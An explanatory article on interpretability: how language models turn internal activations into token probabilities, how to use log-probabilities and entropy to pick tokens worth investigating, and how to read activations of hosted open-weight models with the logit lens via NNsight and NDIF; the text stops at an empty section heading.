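# From Output Probabilities to Model Internals: Token Inspection, the Logit Lens and Remote Access to Activations

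## How a language model turns internal states into token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, which write a reply by drawing one piece at a time from these probabilities. The probabilities show where two continuations were about equally likely and where the model wrote something improbable, but not how the model computed them. Finding that out requires looking at the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computation inside it, studies these activations. Tracing an observation about the output back into the layers requires knowing how the two are connected, and the connection is simpler than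 the size of these models suggests.

### From text to the last layer

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a browser tool for looking inside models, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" as an example in *PatchLens*. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and other models split it differently. A model therefore assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to words as such.

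The model then looks up a vector for each token of the prompt in the embedding matrix, a learned table with one row per vocabulary token. Each vector's length, usually written d, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, the model works with one vector per token position.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-405B has 126. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other positions in the text to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, and it often supplies stored facts. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it:

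h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the attention update, and m_ℓ is the MLP update. The MLP takes as input the vector with the attention update added, so one can inspect the vector at two points in each layer, after the attention update or after the MLP update. Anyone who reports "the state at layer 20" should say which point they mean.

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work follows: the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Written out for a model with L layers, this gives

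h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the embedding. What one layer has written stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative. The final state is thus a running total, and an investigator can stop the addition at any layer and look at the subtotal.

### From the last layer's state to a token

Two formulas cover the rest of the journey:

logits = W_U norm(h_L)

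p = softmax(logits)

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) writes the calculation in one line as p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L)). The vector h_L is the residual stream after the last layer, at the position just before the token the model is predicting. Norm is the final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary token. Multiplying W_U by the normalised vector gives a list of logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns these into p, a list of probabilities of the same length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes vectors as rows and multiplies in the opposite order, which matters when copying a formula into code.

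Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. The classic form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In most current models, each attention and MLP block normalises its own input but not the stream itself, so the model has to normalise the stream after the last block, before applying W_U.

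Each logit is the dot product of the normalised state with one row of W_U, so a token scores highly when the state points in the direction of its row. These rows may be separate parameters, but *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes that some models reuse the rows of the embedding matrix.

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

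with z_i the logit of token i and the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a toy model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of only "Rome" and "Paris", and its last layer outputs the state (7, 1). The root mean square of this state is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1 gives (1.4, 0.2). If the row of W_U for Rome is (2, 1) and the row for Paris is (1, 1), the logits are 3.0 and 1.6. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.802 for Rome and 0.198 for Paris.

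The example also shows that these last steps discard information, so the final state cannot be recovered from the probabilities 0.802 and 0.198. Adding 10 to both logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. Doubling the final state to (14, 2) would also leave them unchanged, because normalisation removes the doubling.

To produce text, the program samples a token from p or takes the most probable one, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, which is one reason to work with log-probabilities.

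The log-probability, or logprob, of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, by convention the natural logarithm. In the toy case, Rome has ln 0.802 = −0.22 and Paris has ln 0.198 = −1.62. A token with probability 1 would have log-probability 0, and less likely tokens have lower values. The gap between the two cities is 1.40, the same as the gap between their logits. In general, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding log-probabilities, so if a word takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.25, the word has probability 0.20 and log-probability −0.22 − 1.39 = −1.61.

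Entropy describes the whole distribution at a position and not any one token in it. The formula is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

and the base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. With Rome at 0.802 and Paris at 0.198 the entropy is 0.72 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, the most that two tokens can reach, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives only 0.08. An improbable token at a position of low entropy is a different event from an improbable token at a position of high entropy. In the second case most of the candidates were improbable anyway.

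### A prediction at every position

The two formulas apply at every position in the prompt, with the same unembedding each time. For the Colosseum prompt, the model computes a distribution over what might follow "The", another over what might follow "The Colosseum is", and so on up to "of", where Rome should be the most probable next token. A chat interface uses only the last distribution and hides the others. When Lincroft and her co-authors ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, the participants were confused that the model makes a prediction at every position, and an unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session.

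Attention in these models has a causal mask, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The state and prediction at "Colosseum" are therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention a city or a fire. This lets an investigator run a finished text through the model once and read, at each position, the distribution from which the model would have drawn the next token.

Because of the mask, only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. This makes it the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the whole prompt. Anything the model computes at "Colosseum" can influence the prediction of Rome only if attention carries it forward to "of".

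A language model computes the distribution for each token at the position before it, so it is easy to inspect the wrong position by one. To see why a reply contains the token "Paris", one has to read the state just before "Paris". At the position of "Paris" itself, the model already has that token as input and is predicting the next one.

### What the output leaves open

A language model computes its output probabilities by applying the final normalisation, then W_U, then softmax to the last layer's state. The logit lens applies the same steps to the state after an earlier layer, which is possible because that state is a vector of the same length d. Northeastern University's course page *Week 1* illustrates this with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which successive readouts are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". Readouts from earlier layers may not be meaningful, since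 training fits W_U only to the last layer's states. But they express the model's internal states in the same form as its output, as probabilities over the same vocabulary.

If we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, one from the embedding and one from each attention and MLP block (Ferrando et al.). Different contributions can produce the same output. If a model ends with Rome and Paris at 0.5 each, perhaps no layer ever favoured either city, or perhaps the first twenty layers built up a lead of 3 logits for Rome and the remaining layers added 3 to Paris. Both histories end in the same two probabilities and the same entropy of 1 bit, so the output alone cannot distinguish them. In the second case, an investigator would want to know what in the later layers cancelled Rome's lead.

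In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network of four noisy binary units with a feed-forward chain that has the same statistical relation between input and output at a given delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

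That is a proof about very small networks. Their evidence from language models is less rigorous but closer to practice. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. The task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and accuracy ranged from 98.9 to 99.8 per cent. The researchers then swapped activations between runs to look for the smallest set of attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that carried the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five needed two. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than equal probabilities, and the count depends on the threshold for success. At a threshold of 0.95, models that differ only in seed need two or three heads. Still, nobody could have predicted the number of heads from the accuracy scores.

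Of two models whose outputs look the same, one may rely on a sound feature of the input and the other on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this risk as a reason to examine internal mechanisms. They add that an anomaly in behaviour is a reasonable place to start, and a strange token is such an anomaly.

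Elhage et al. observe that, setting normalisation aside, one could rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The numbers in the stream would change, but the attention patterns and the values inside the MLPs would not, because each block undoes the rotation when it reads. The readouts at earlier layers would also stay the same, because W_U rotates with the stream. This is a good reason to compare layers through the readout and to distrust claims about what an individual number in a residual-stream vector means.

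Access to the activations does not guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Even in this small network, a search found many different subnetworks that reproduced the function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable subnetworks in the Pythia family of language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Examining the activations rules out some explanations that fit the output, but usually more than one remains. Choosing between them takes experiments that change an activation and observe the effect.

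The work therefore proceeds in a fixed order. The investigator first chooses a token whose log-probability, or the entropy at its position, needs explaining, then gets access to the activations of the model that produced it, or of the nearest model that allows this. The investigator replays the recorded text, checks that the probabilities match, and chooses a quantity to explain, usually the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of a rival. The next step is to read that quantity at every layer with the logit lens and check whether the lens distorts the early layers. If it does, the investigator switches to a fitted lens, which first passes each state through a map estimated from data. After comparing the pattern with earlier lens results from similar models, the investigator intervenes and measures whether the output changes. One such intervention is activation patching, which replaces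 an activation in one run with its counterpart from another. The final conclusions should claim only as much as the interventions support.

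## Choosing the token to investigate from output probabilities

A reply of 400 tokens comes from 400 predictions, and most need no explanation. Once a model has written "How can I assist", the word "you" follows with near certainty. The positions worth tracing through the model's layers are the few where the model gave another token substantial probability, or where sampling picked a token with a low probability. Log-probabilities locate these positions, but providers return at most part of the distribution, which distorts some of the signals investigators use to choose positions.

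### What a request returns

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes two settings for returning token probabilities. Setting logprobs to true returns the log-probability of each token in the reply. Setting top_logprobs to a number from 0 to 20 also returns up to that many of the most likely tokens at each position. In the page's sample response, the first token is "Hello", with a log-probability of −0.317, and the other of the two tokens listed is "Hi", at −1.319. These correspond to probabilities of 72.8 and 26.7 per cent, which leaves about 0.4 per cent for the rest of the vocabulary.

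The user therefore sees at most twenty candidates out of perhaps 100,000. If the chosen token falls outside the top twenty, OpenAI returns the placeholder −9999.0 instead of its log-probability. The placeholder shows only that the token was no likelier than the twentieth candidate. A single placeholder left in by mistake lowers the mean log-probability of a 400-token reply by about 25.

It is best to request log-probabilities when generating the reply, because OpenAI's interface returns them only for tokens the model outputs and cannot score an old reply. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a browser tool for reading two models' replies side by side. Turning on its probability display sends the prompt again, so unless the temperature is zero, the probabilities may belong to a different reply from the one the reader first saw.

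Temperature raises a further question about what the numbers mean. It is a setting, T, that divides the logits before softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperatures below 1 concentrate the probability on the leading candidates, and temperatures above 1 spread it out. A provider could report log-probabilities from before or after dividing the logits by the temperature, and OpenAI's entries for logprobs and temperature do not specify which. The two are the same at T = 1, so that is the safest setting for this work.

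If a reply was generated at a temperature other than 1, a short test can help show whether the provider reports log probabilities from before or after temperature is applied. The investigator runs the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5 and compares the gap between the top two candidates for the first token. In the sample response, the gap between "Hello" and "Hi" is 1.00. If the provider reports values after temperature, the gap at T = 0.5 will be 2.00. An unchanged gap is harder to interpret, because the provider may report values before temperature or the service may have ignored the setting. A commenter in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suspected that OpenAI was ignoring the temperature setting for some GPT-5 models.

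### Which providers return log-probabilities

OpenAI's sample request uses GPT-6 Sol with its reasoning effort set to "none", so the model answers without first writing out a chain of reasoning. This setting matters because, according to an error message that commenters quote in the same forum thread, log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as accepting "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it, so they presumably return no log-probabilities.

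Users cannot always get the documented maximum of twenty alternatives. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, users request log-probabilities through a field called include. One forum user tested four models there in early 2026. Setting top_logprobs without the include field produced a normal reply with no log-probabilities and no warning. With both set, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for as few as two. Another commenter later got GPT-5.4 to accept twenty, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In a separate thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported an empty list whenever Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the reply into a fixed format, was on. A one-line trial request is worth making before collecting more data.

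Google has stopped offering log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. LangChain, a library that connects programs to many models, documents a range of 1 to 20 candidates for Google's setting. In 2026, a developer posting as J_Kvt found, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models but gave no reason.

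Anthropic's public interface did not offer log-probabilities for Claude models when Berry surveyed the field in April 2026. For open-weight models, access depends on the host. Berry obtained log-probabilities for selected Hugging Face models hosted by Fireworks or Together. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, passed them on for OpenAI's models but not for most open-weight models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has every logit and can compute the full distribution at any temperature.

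Providers likely have several reasons for the restrictions. A list of probabilities carries much more information than a single sampled token, so a competitor could train an imitation of the model with fewer queries. Full logits would also expose part of the model. Each list of logits is W_U multiplied by a vector of length d, so if d is 8,000, all the lists lie in a space of 8,000 dimensions, however large the vocabulary. Anyone who collected somewhat more than 8,000 complete lists could work out d and learn a good deal about W_U. Full lists would also add a lot of data to each reply. At four bytes per number, 100,000 log-probabilities take up 400 kilobytes, so a 400-token reply would come with 160 megabytes of them.

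### Signals that pick out a token

The simplest signal is a low probability for the token the model wrote. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting models as they write code, and uses surprisal, the negative log-probability, to measure how unlikely the token was. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits.

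A token's surprisal should be compared with the entropy at its position, which is the expected surprisal there. A surprisal of 5 bits is ordinary where the entropy is 5 bits, but where the entropy is 1 bit it is unusual and there is probably something to explain. Entropy can also be high where the chosen token was the most probable one but had many plausible alternatives.

The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. Esmaeili describes it as a measure of how decisive a prediction is, which is different from whether the prediction is correct. A margin in percentage points can mislead, since candidates at 50 and 49 per cent have the same margin as candidates at 2 and 1 per cent. The difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities is more useful for tracing a token through the layers. At T = 1 it equals the difference between their logits, and truncation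 does not change it as long as both tokens are on the list. The same two tokens also serve as the target (the token to explain) and the foil (the alternative to compare it with) that the later steps need.

A fourth approach is to compare two models or two prompts and look for tokens whose probabilities change. This works only while the preceding text is the same. LLMbench has a button that jumps to positions where two replies have different tokens, and in Berry's main example it finds 281 of them. The shorter reply has 287 tokens, so the replies differ at nearly every position that can be compared. Once two replies have diverged, token 100 in one has no particular relation to token 100 in the other. If both models divide text into tokens the same way, the first difference is the informative one, because up to that point they were continuing the same text.

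Comparisons between prompts need a baseline as well. Berry made small changes to one prompt, such as adding "please" or a full stop, and measured how many words the new replies shared with the original. The overlap averaged 37.8 per cent, and was 33 per cent when a full stop was added. But five runs of the unchanged prompt shared only 42.4 per cent of their words with each other. If LLMbench computes both figures in the same way, most of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt is ordinary variation between samples. A far better measure than word overlap would be the probability of one particular token after the same text under each prompt.

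### Positions where the answer branches

None of these signals establishes that a token affected the rest of the reply. To test that by resampling, the investigator keeps the reply up to that position, inserts each leading candidate in turn, and has the model finish the reply many times from each. If one candidate leads to the answer "yes" in 18 of 20 continuations and the other in 17 of 20, the choice made little difference to the answer, however close the two were in probability. If the counts are 18 and 5, the choice had a large effect on the answer.

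Testing five candidates at each of 400 positions, with 20 continuations per candidate, would require generating 40,000 replies. Using log-probabilities to select ten positions first reduces that to 1,000, but the search will then miss any branching position where the probabilities looked unremarkable.

TokenScope lets a user easily replace a token by clicking on it and picking or typing an alternative. The tool then generates a new continuation from that point and keeps both versions in a tree. In Esmaeili's example, a small model writes a sorting function, and the user replaces "return" with "print". A single continuation from each branch shows that the texts differ, but not whether they would usually differ. The tool also averages its measurements over expressions, statements or lines of Python, so a programmer can find an uncertain line before looking for the token responsible. It needs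 attention weights as well as probabilities, so it can't be used with most closed models.

Some evidence exists on how replacing part of a model's output affects the result, but it concerns whole steps of work rather than single tokens. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on scientific tasks in eight domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. In one experiment, they started agents off with steps copied from an earlier successful or failed run, ranging from the first step or two to nearly the whole run. They then compared the success rates with those of agents that started from nothing.

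On routine workflows, such as predicting material properties by machine learning, giving agents one or two successful steps was enough to raise performance above the baseline, while steps from failed runs had little effect. In three harder domains, including identifying molecules from their spectra, agents improved only when they received almost all of a successful run. The researchers compared these results with the log-probabilities of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models they tested. The mean was −0.20 per token in the routine domains and −0.27 in the harder ones, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 82 and 76 per cent.

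In the harder domains, then, a good start did not decide the outcome. But a copied step includes the results of tool calls, so it gives the agent information as well as a direction, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Averages over a whole domain also cannot show which positions matter. Ríos-García and colleagues give reason to expect the effect of early choices to vary with the task, but they do not test whether high-entropy tokens are where answers branch.

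### A worked example: position 26

Berry's main example shows how a truncated list affects entropy. Berry asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o the same question about Italo Calvino's *Cybernetics and Ghosts* and its relevance to AI, then compared their replies at the 26th token.

After Gemini wrote "particularly", LLMbench lists five candidates for the next token: "the" (15.11 per cent), "through" (13.91), "in" (12.80), "concerning" (11.76) and "themes" (11.76). Gemini's sampled token was "concerning". After GPT-4o mentioned that Calvino gave the lecture in Turin, its candidates were "and" (49.27 per cent), a full stop (37.19), "as" (8.17), a comma (4.73) and "during" (0.36), and it continued with "and". Berry reports an entropy of 2.315 bits for Gemini and 1.567 for GPT-4o.

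Entropy depends on the whole distribution, but Gemini's five candidates account for only 65.34 per cent of it. LLMbench calculated its published entropy as if these were the only possible tokens. Dividing each published percentage by 65.34 gives 0.231, 0.213, 0.196, 0.180 and 0.180, which add up to 1 and have an entropy of 2.315 bits, the published value.

Berry does not estimate the true entropy, but the same percentages give a lower limit. Write r for the probability missing from a list of k tokens, and p_k for the probability of the last token on it. If no omitted token is likelier than that one, then

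H ≥ Σ_(i≤k) p_i log₂(1/p_i) + r log₂(1/p_k)

For Gemini, the five listed tokens contribute 0.412 + 0.396 + 0.380 + 0.363 + 0.363 = 1.91 bits to the entropy. The omitted tokens have a combined probability of 0.3466. Each has a probability of at most 0.1176, and therefore a surprisal of at least log₂(1/0.1176) = 3.09 bits, so together they contribute at least 1.07 bits. The true entropy is therefore at least about 2.98 bits, but it could be much higher. If 1,000 tokens shared the missing probability equally, it would be 5.9 bits.

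GPT-4o's list omits only 0.28 per cent of the probability, so its published entropy is nearly right. The same formula gives a minimum of 1.59 bits, and spreading the missing probability over 100,000 tokens raises the entropy only to 1.64. The published gap between the two models is 0.75 bits, but the true gap is at least 1.3.

Five tokens can have an entropy of at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If LLMbench always rescales its lists in this way, no position can score higher, and a position with six plausible continuations gets much the same score as one with 600. The ranking is therefore least reliable among the most uncertain positions, which a reader would look at first. Requesting twenty candidates raises the maximum to 4.32 bits and usually leaves out less probability. It is good practice to report the missing probability next to any entropy computed from a truncated list.

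The corrected figure also shows that "concerning" was an ordinary draw from a wide distribution, since its surprisal of 3.09 bits is well above the published entropy but close to the corrected minimum of 2.98. In another of Berry's runs, Gemini's 26th token was "intersects", which had a probability of 1.63 per cent (a surprisal of 5.94 bits) at a position with a published entropy of 1.644 bits. That entropy is probably too low as well, but it would have to be more than 4 bits too low for "intersects" to be an ordinary draw.

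GPT-4o's position would be better than Gemini's for tracing a choice through the layers. "And" and the full stop together hold 86 per cent of the probability and differ by 0.28 in log-probability, so they make a natural target and foil. Gemini's position has no obvious foil. But both models are closed, so an investigator who wants activations would have to look for a similar position in an open-weight model.

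### What high entropy does not tell

A model may split its probability evenly between "large" and "big", between "in" and "through", or between 1912 and 1913 as someone's birth year. The entropy is 1 bit and the margin is zero in all three cases, so these measures can't distinguish uncertainty about a fact from a choice of synonym or grammar. Berry acknowledges this problem and adds another possibility, a stock hedge that the model has learned to produce at certain points.

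Berry may be right that a different token at position 26 of Gemini's reply would have changed the shape of the argument, but the list of candidates cannot establish this. "Particularly in the themes" and "particularly concerning themes" could easily lead to the same claim a few words later. Finding out would require continuing the text from each candidate. In another Gemini reply to the same prompt, the token with the highest entropy was "the".

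Grouping candidates by meaning removes some of the ambiguity. If the candidates are "big" at 40 per cent, "large" at 35 and "small" at 25, the entropy over tokens is 1.56 bits. Counting "big" and "large" as one answer makes the split 75 to 25 and lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits, which is closer to the model's uncertainty about size. Grouping requires judgement, and words such as "the" or "through" have too little meaning on their own to be grouped without their continuations.

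*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) treats low log-probabilities as a sign of a higher risk of hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements. It presents a tool that displays log-probabilities in a browser for people who do not program, such as compliance officers. The tool also offers checks that do not depend on the model's own probabilities. Several other models can grade a reply, and if the model answered from retrieved documents, the tool can check each claim in the reply against them.

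These checks are useful because a model can state a falsehood with high probability, and a search for uncertain tokens will miss it. The researchers checked 18 of the tool's metrics against standard software libraries. This confirms that the tool calculates them correctly, but it doesn't show that improbable tokens tend to be false.

When the doubt does concern a fact, the token to investigate is usually the first one where the candidate answers differ. If a tokeniser splits 1912 into "19" and "12", the "19" may be nearly certain and the doubt appears only at "12". If the candidates are two surnames, the doubt normally appears at the first token, and the rest of the name then follows with high probability. Averaging over whole words can hide the uncertain token in either case.

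To find the chosen position again later, the investigator should save the exact prompt and reply, the tokens with their log-probabilities and listed alternatives, the model's name, the temperature and the date. LLMbench exports most of this with a saved comparison. The record matters because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the same request may later give different probabilities.

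## Getting access to the activations of a hosted model

An investigator who has saved the prompt and reply can run the text through a model again at any time. Reading the activations during that run is harder when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on someone else's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not return activations through their ordinary interfaces, so an investigator studying a reply from a closed model has to look for the same behaviour in an open-weight one. There are several ways to get activations from open-weight models, which differ in who may use them, which models they cover and who else sees the prompt.

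### Levels of access

An investigator who can see only a model's text can estimate the probability of an answer by sampling many replies. If the model writes "Paris" in 30 of 100 replies, the probability of that answer is about 30 per cent, give or take 9 points, but measuring a probability of 0.1 per cent would take many thousands of replies. If the host returns log-probabilities, the investigator can get these probabilities from one request, at least for the candidates the host lists.

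With read access to activations, users can apply the logit lens and probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from an activation. The lens also needs the model's final normalisation and W_U, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. In Llama 3.1 70B, W_U has 128,256 rows of 8,192 numbers and takes up 2.1 GB at 16 bits per number.

Users who can change activations can run experiments such as activation patching, which can test whether the model uses what a lens shows. Someone who holds the weights can do all of this, can also retrain the model, and has a fixed copy that no provider will update. A host can let users change activations without giving them the weights, as the main research service does.

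That service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes, because users can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or alter the computation in between. Several companies do sell embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, but these usually come from a separate model and give one vector for the whole text, not one per layer and token.

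Some companies read activations for their own purposes. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, mention probes that detect misuse of Gemini and others that Anthropic has evaluated on live traffic. They also explain that an ordinary server cannot simply return activations, because serving engines record the model's sequence of GPU operations once and replay it with fixed memory addresses, which leaves no point at which a user's code can run. The usual attention routine never stores the full table of attention scores, so the server cannot return it unless someone rewrites the routine. Companies that host open-weight models generally run engines of this kind, so paying for Llama by the token does not give access to its activations either.

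### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

NNsight is a Python package that lets a user's code read and change values inside a PyTorch model, and NDIF is a service that runs such code on large models it keeps loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built both because few researchers could run large models themselves (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much stronger open-weight models were available.

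The user first names a model. For remote work, NNsight sets up the model's structure on the user's computer without its weights, so the user can refer to "the output of layer 20" even on a laptop that can't hold the model. The user then writes the experiment inside a block of code called a trace, but nothing runs yet.

NNsight turns the block into an intervention graph. PyTorch already treats a model as a graph in which values feed operations and operations produce new values. The intervention graph is a second, smaller graph, made of the user's own operations, with two kinds of connection to the model's graph. If V and A are the model's values and operations, and V′ and A′ are the user's, then

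getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value out of the model into the user's calculation, and a setter carries a result back. The combined graph must have no loops. A user can therefore read layer 12 and use the result to change layer 15 in the same run, but using layer 30 to change layer 20 would take two runs, because layer 30 depends on layer 20.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate this with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Their code sets three neurons in the MLP of layer 16 to 10 at the last position, and the model then predicts "lie". The setter writes the 10 into the MLP, and a getter reads the final logits.

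NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which runs it on the machines that hold the model. The user's code executes at the chosen layers as the model reaches them. NDIF returns only the values that the user has marked with save() and discards everything else, including intermediate results of the user's calculation.

Newer versions of the package put less emphasis on the graph. The current documentation for nnsight, version 0.8.4, describes a trace as ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model, and users have to write their reads and changes in the order in which the model reaches them. The following sketch adapts its examples of the logit lens and of remote execution to Llama:

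```python
import nnsight
nnsight.CONFIG.set_default_api_key("paste your key here")
prompt = "The Colosseum is in the city of"
llama = nnsight.TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    readout = nnsight.save([])
    for layer in llama.model.layers:
        state = layer.output[:, -1:]
        logits = llama.lm_head(llama.model.norm(state))[0, -1]
        top = logits.float().log_softmax(-1).topk(10)
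        readout.append((top.values, top.indices))
```

The loop goes through the layers in order. At each layer, it takes the state at the last position ("of"), applies the final normalisation and W_U (`norm` and `lm_head` in Llama's code), and keeps the ten most probable tokens with their log-probabilities. The log-probabilities have to be computed on the server because softmax needs every logit, and the sketch returns only ten values per layer. Each layer's entropy has to be computed there for the same reason.

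The target and foil may not be among the top ten tokens in the early layers, so a real experiment should also use their token IDs to save their values.

### How much data to bring back

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and the size of a download depends almost entirely on what the user saves at each of them. The states themselves are vectors of 8,192 numbers, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) each they come to

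80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 MB per token

The full lens logits at 32 bits come to

80 × 128,256 × 4 bytes = 41 MB per token

They are about 31 times as large as the states because the vocabulary is nearly 16 times as large as the width and each number takes twice the space. Ten tokens per layer, with 4 bytes for each token's number and 4 for its log-probability, come to only

80 × 10 × 8 bytes = 6.4 kB per token

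The table applies these figures to a reply of 400 tokens. The last column assumes a connection of 60 MB per second, about the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

| Saved at every layer | Per token | 400 tokens | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lens logits | 41 MB | 16.4 GB | 4.6 minutes |
| States | 1.3 MB | 524 MB | 9 seconds |
| Top ten tokens | 6.4 kB | 2.6 MB | 0.04 seconds |
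| Target and foil only | 640 bytes | 256 kB | 0.004 seconds |

The lens should therefore run on the server. Downloading the states and applying W_U locally also works for a few positions, and it lets an investigator try another lens later without a new request. But the download is slow for a whole collection of texts. The states from 200 replies of 400 tokens each amount to 105 GB, which would take 29 minutes to transfer at the same speed.

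The server's memory is also a limit. A user who applies the lens to all 400 positions and keeps the logits from all 80 layers uses 16.4 GB of memory on a GPU that other people may be sharing. The sketch avoids this by selecting one position before multiplying by W_U and keeping only ten tokens from each layer before moving to the next.

With very large models, no single GPU holds all of W_U or all of a layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to compute the logit lens for models of up to 70 billion parameters across several GPUs, without first gathering the weights or activations in one place.

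### Speed and waiting time

In a paper later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared NNsight with other libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. Activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences with Llama-3.1-8B took 0.335 seconds in NNsight, 0.332 in TransformerLens, 0.348 in pyvene and 0.352 in baukit. Loading the model took 6.0 seconds in NNsight and 20.6 in TransformerLens, which converts the weights into its own format. For someone working on their own machine, these differences are too small to determine which library to use.

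One experiment compared a local machine with NDIF, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the local machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so users skipped this step. Sending the request and receiving the result added roughly the same delay for every model size. In this set-up, remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

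NDIF was also compared with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer to be changed and then send them back, whereas NDIF changes them on the machine that already holds them and can return only the logit difference.

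None of these tests measures how long a request waits behind other people's. NDIF's users share one loaded copy of each model. This suits jobs that last a fraction of a second, but on a busy day or behind a few heavy requests, the wait could easily be longer than the loading time that NDIF saves. It makes sense to develop an experiment on a small model at home and send it to the large one only when it works. GPT-2 runs on any laptop, and the code is the same except for the layer names.

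### Who can use NDIF

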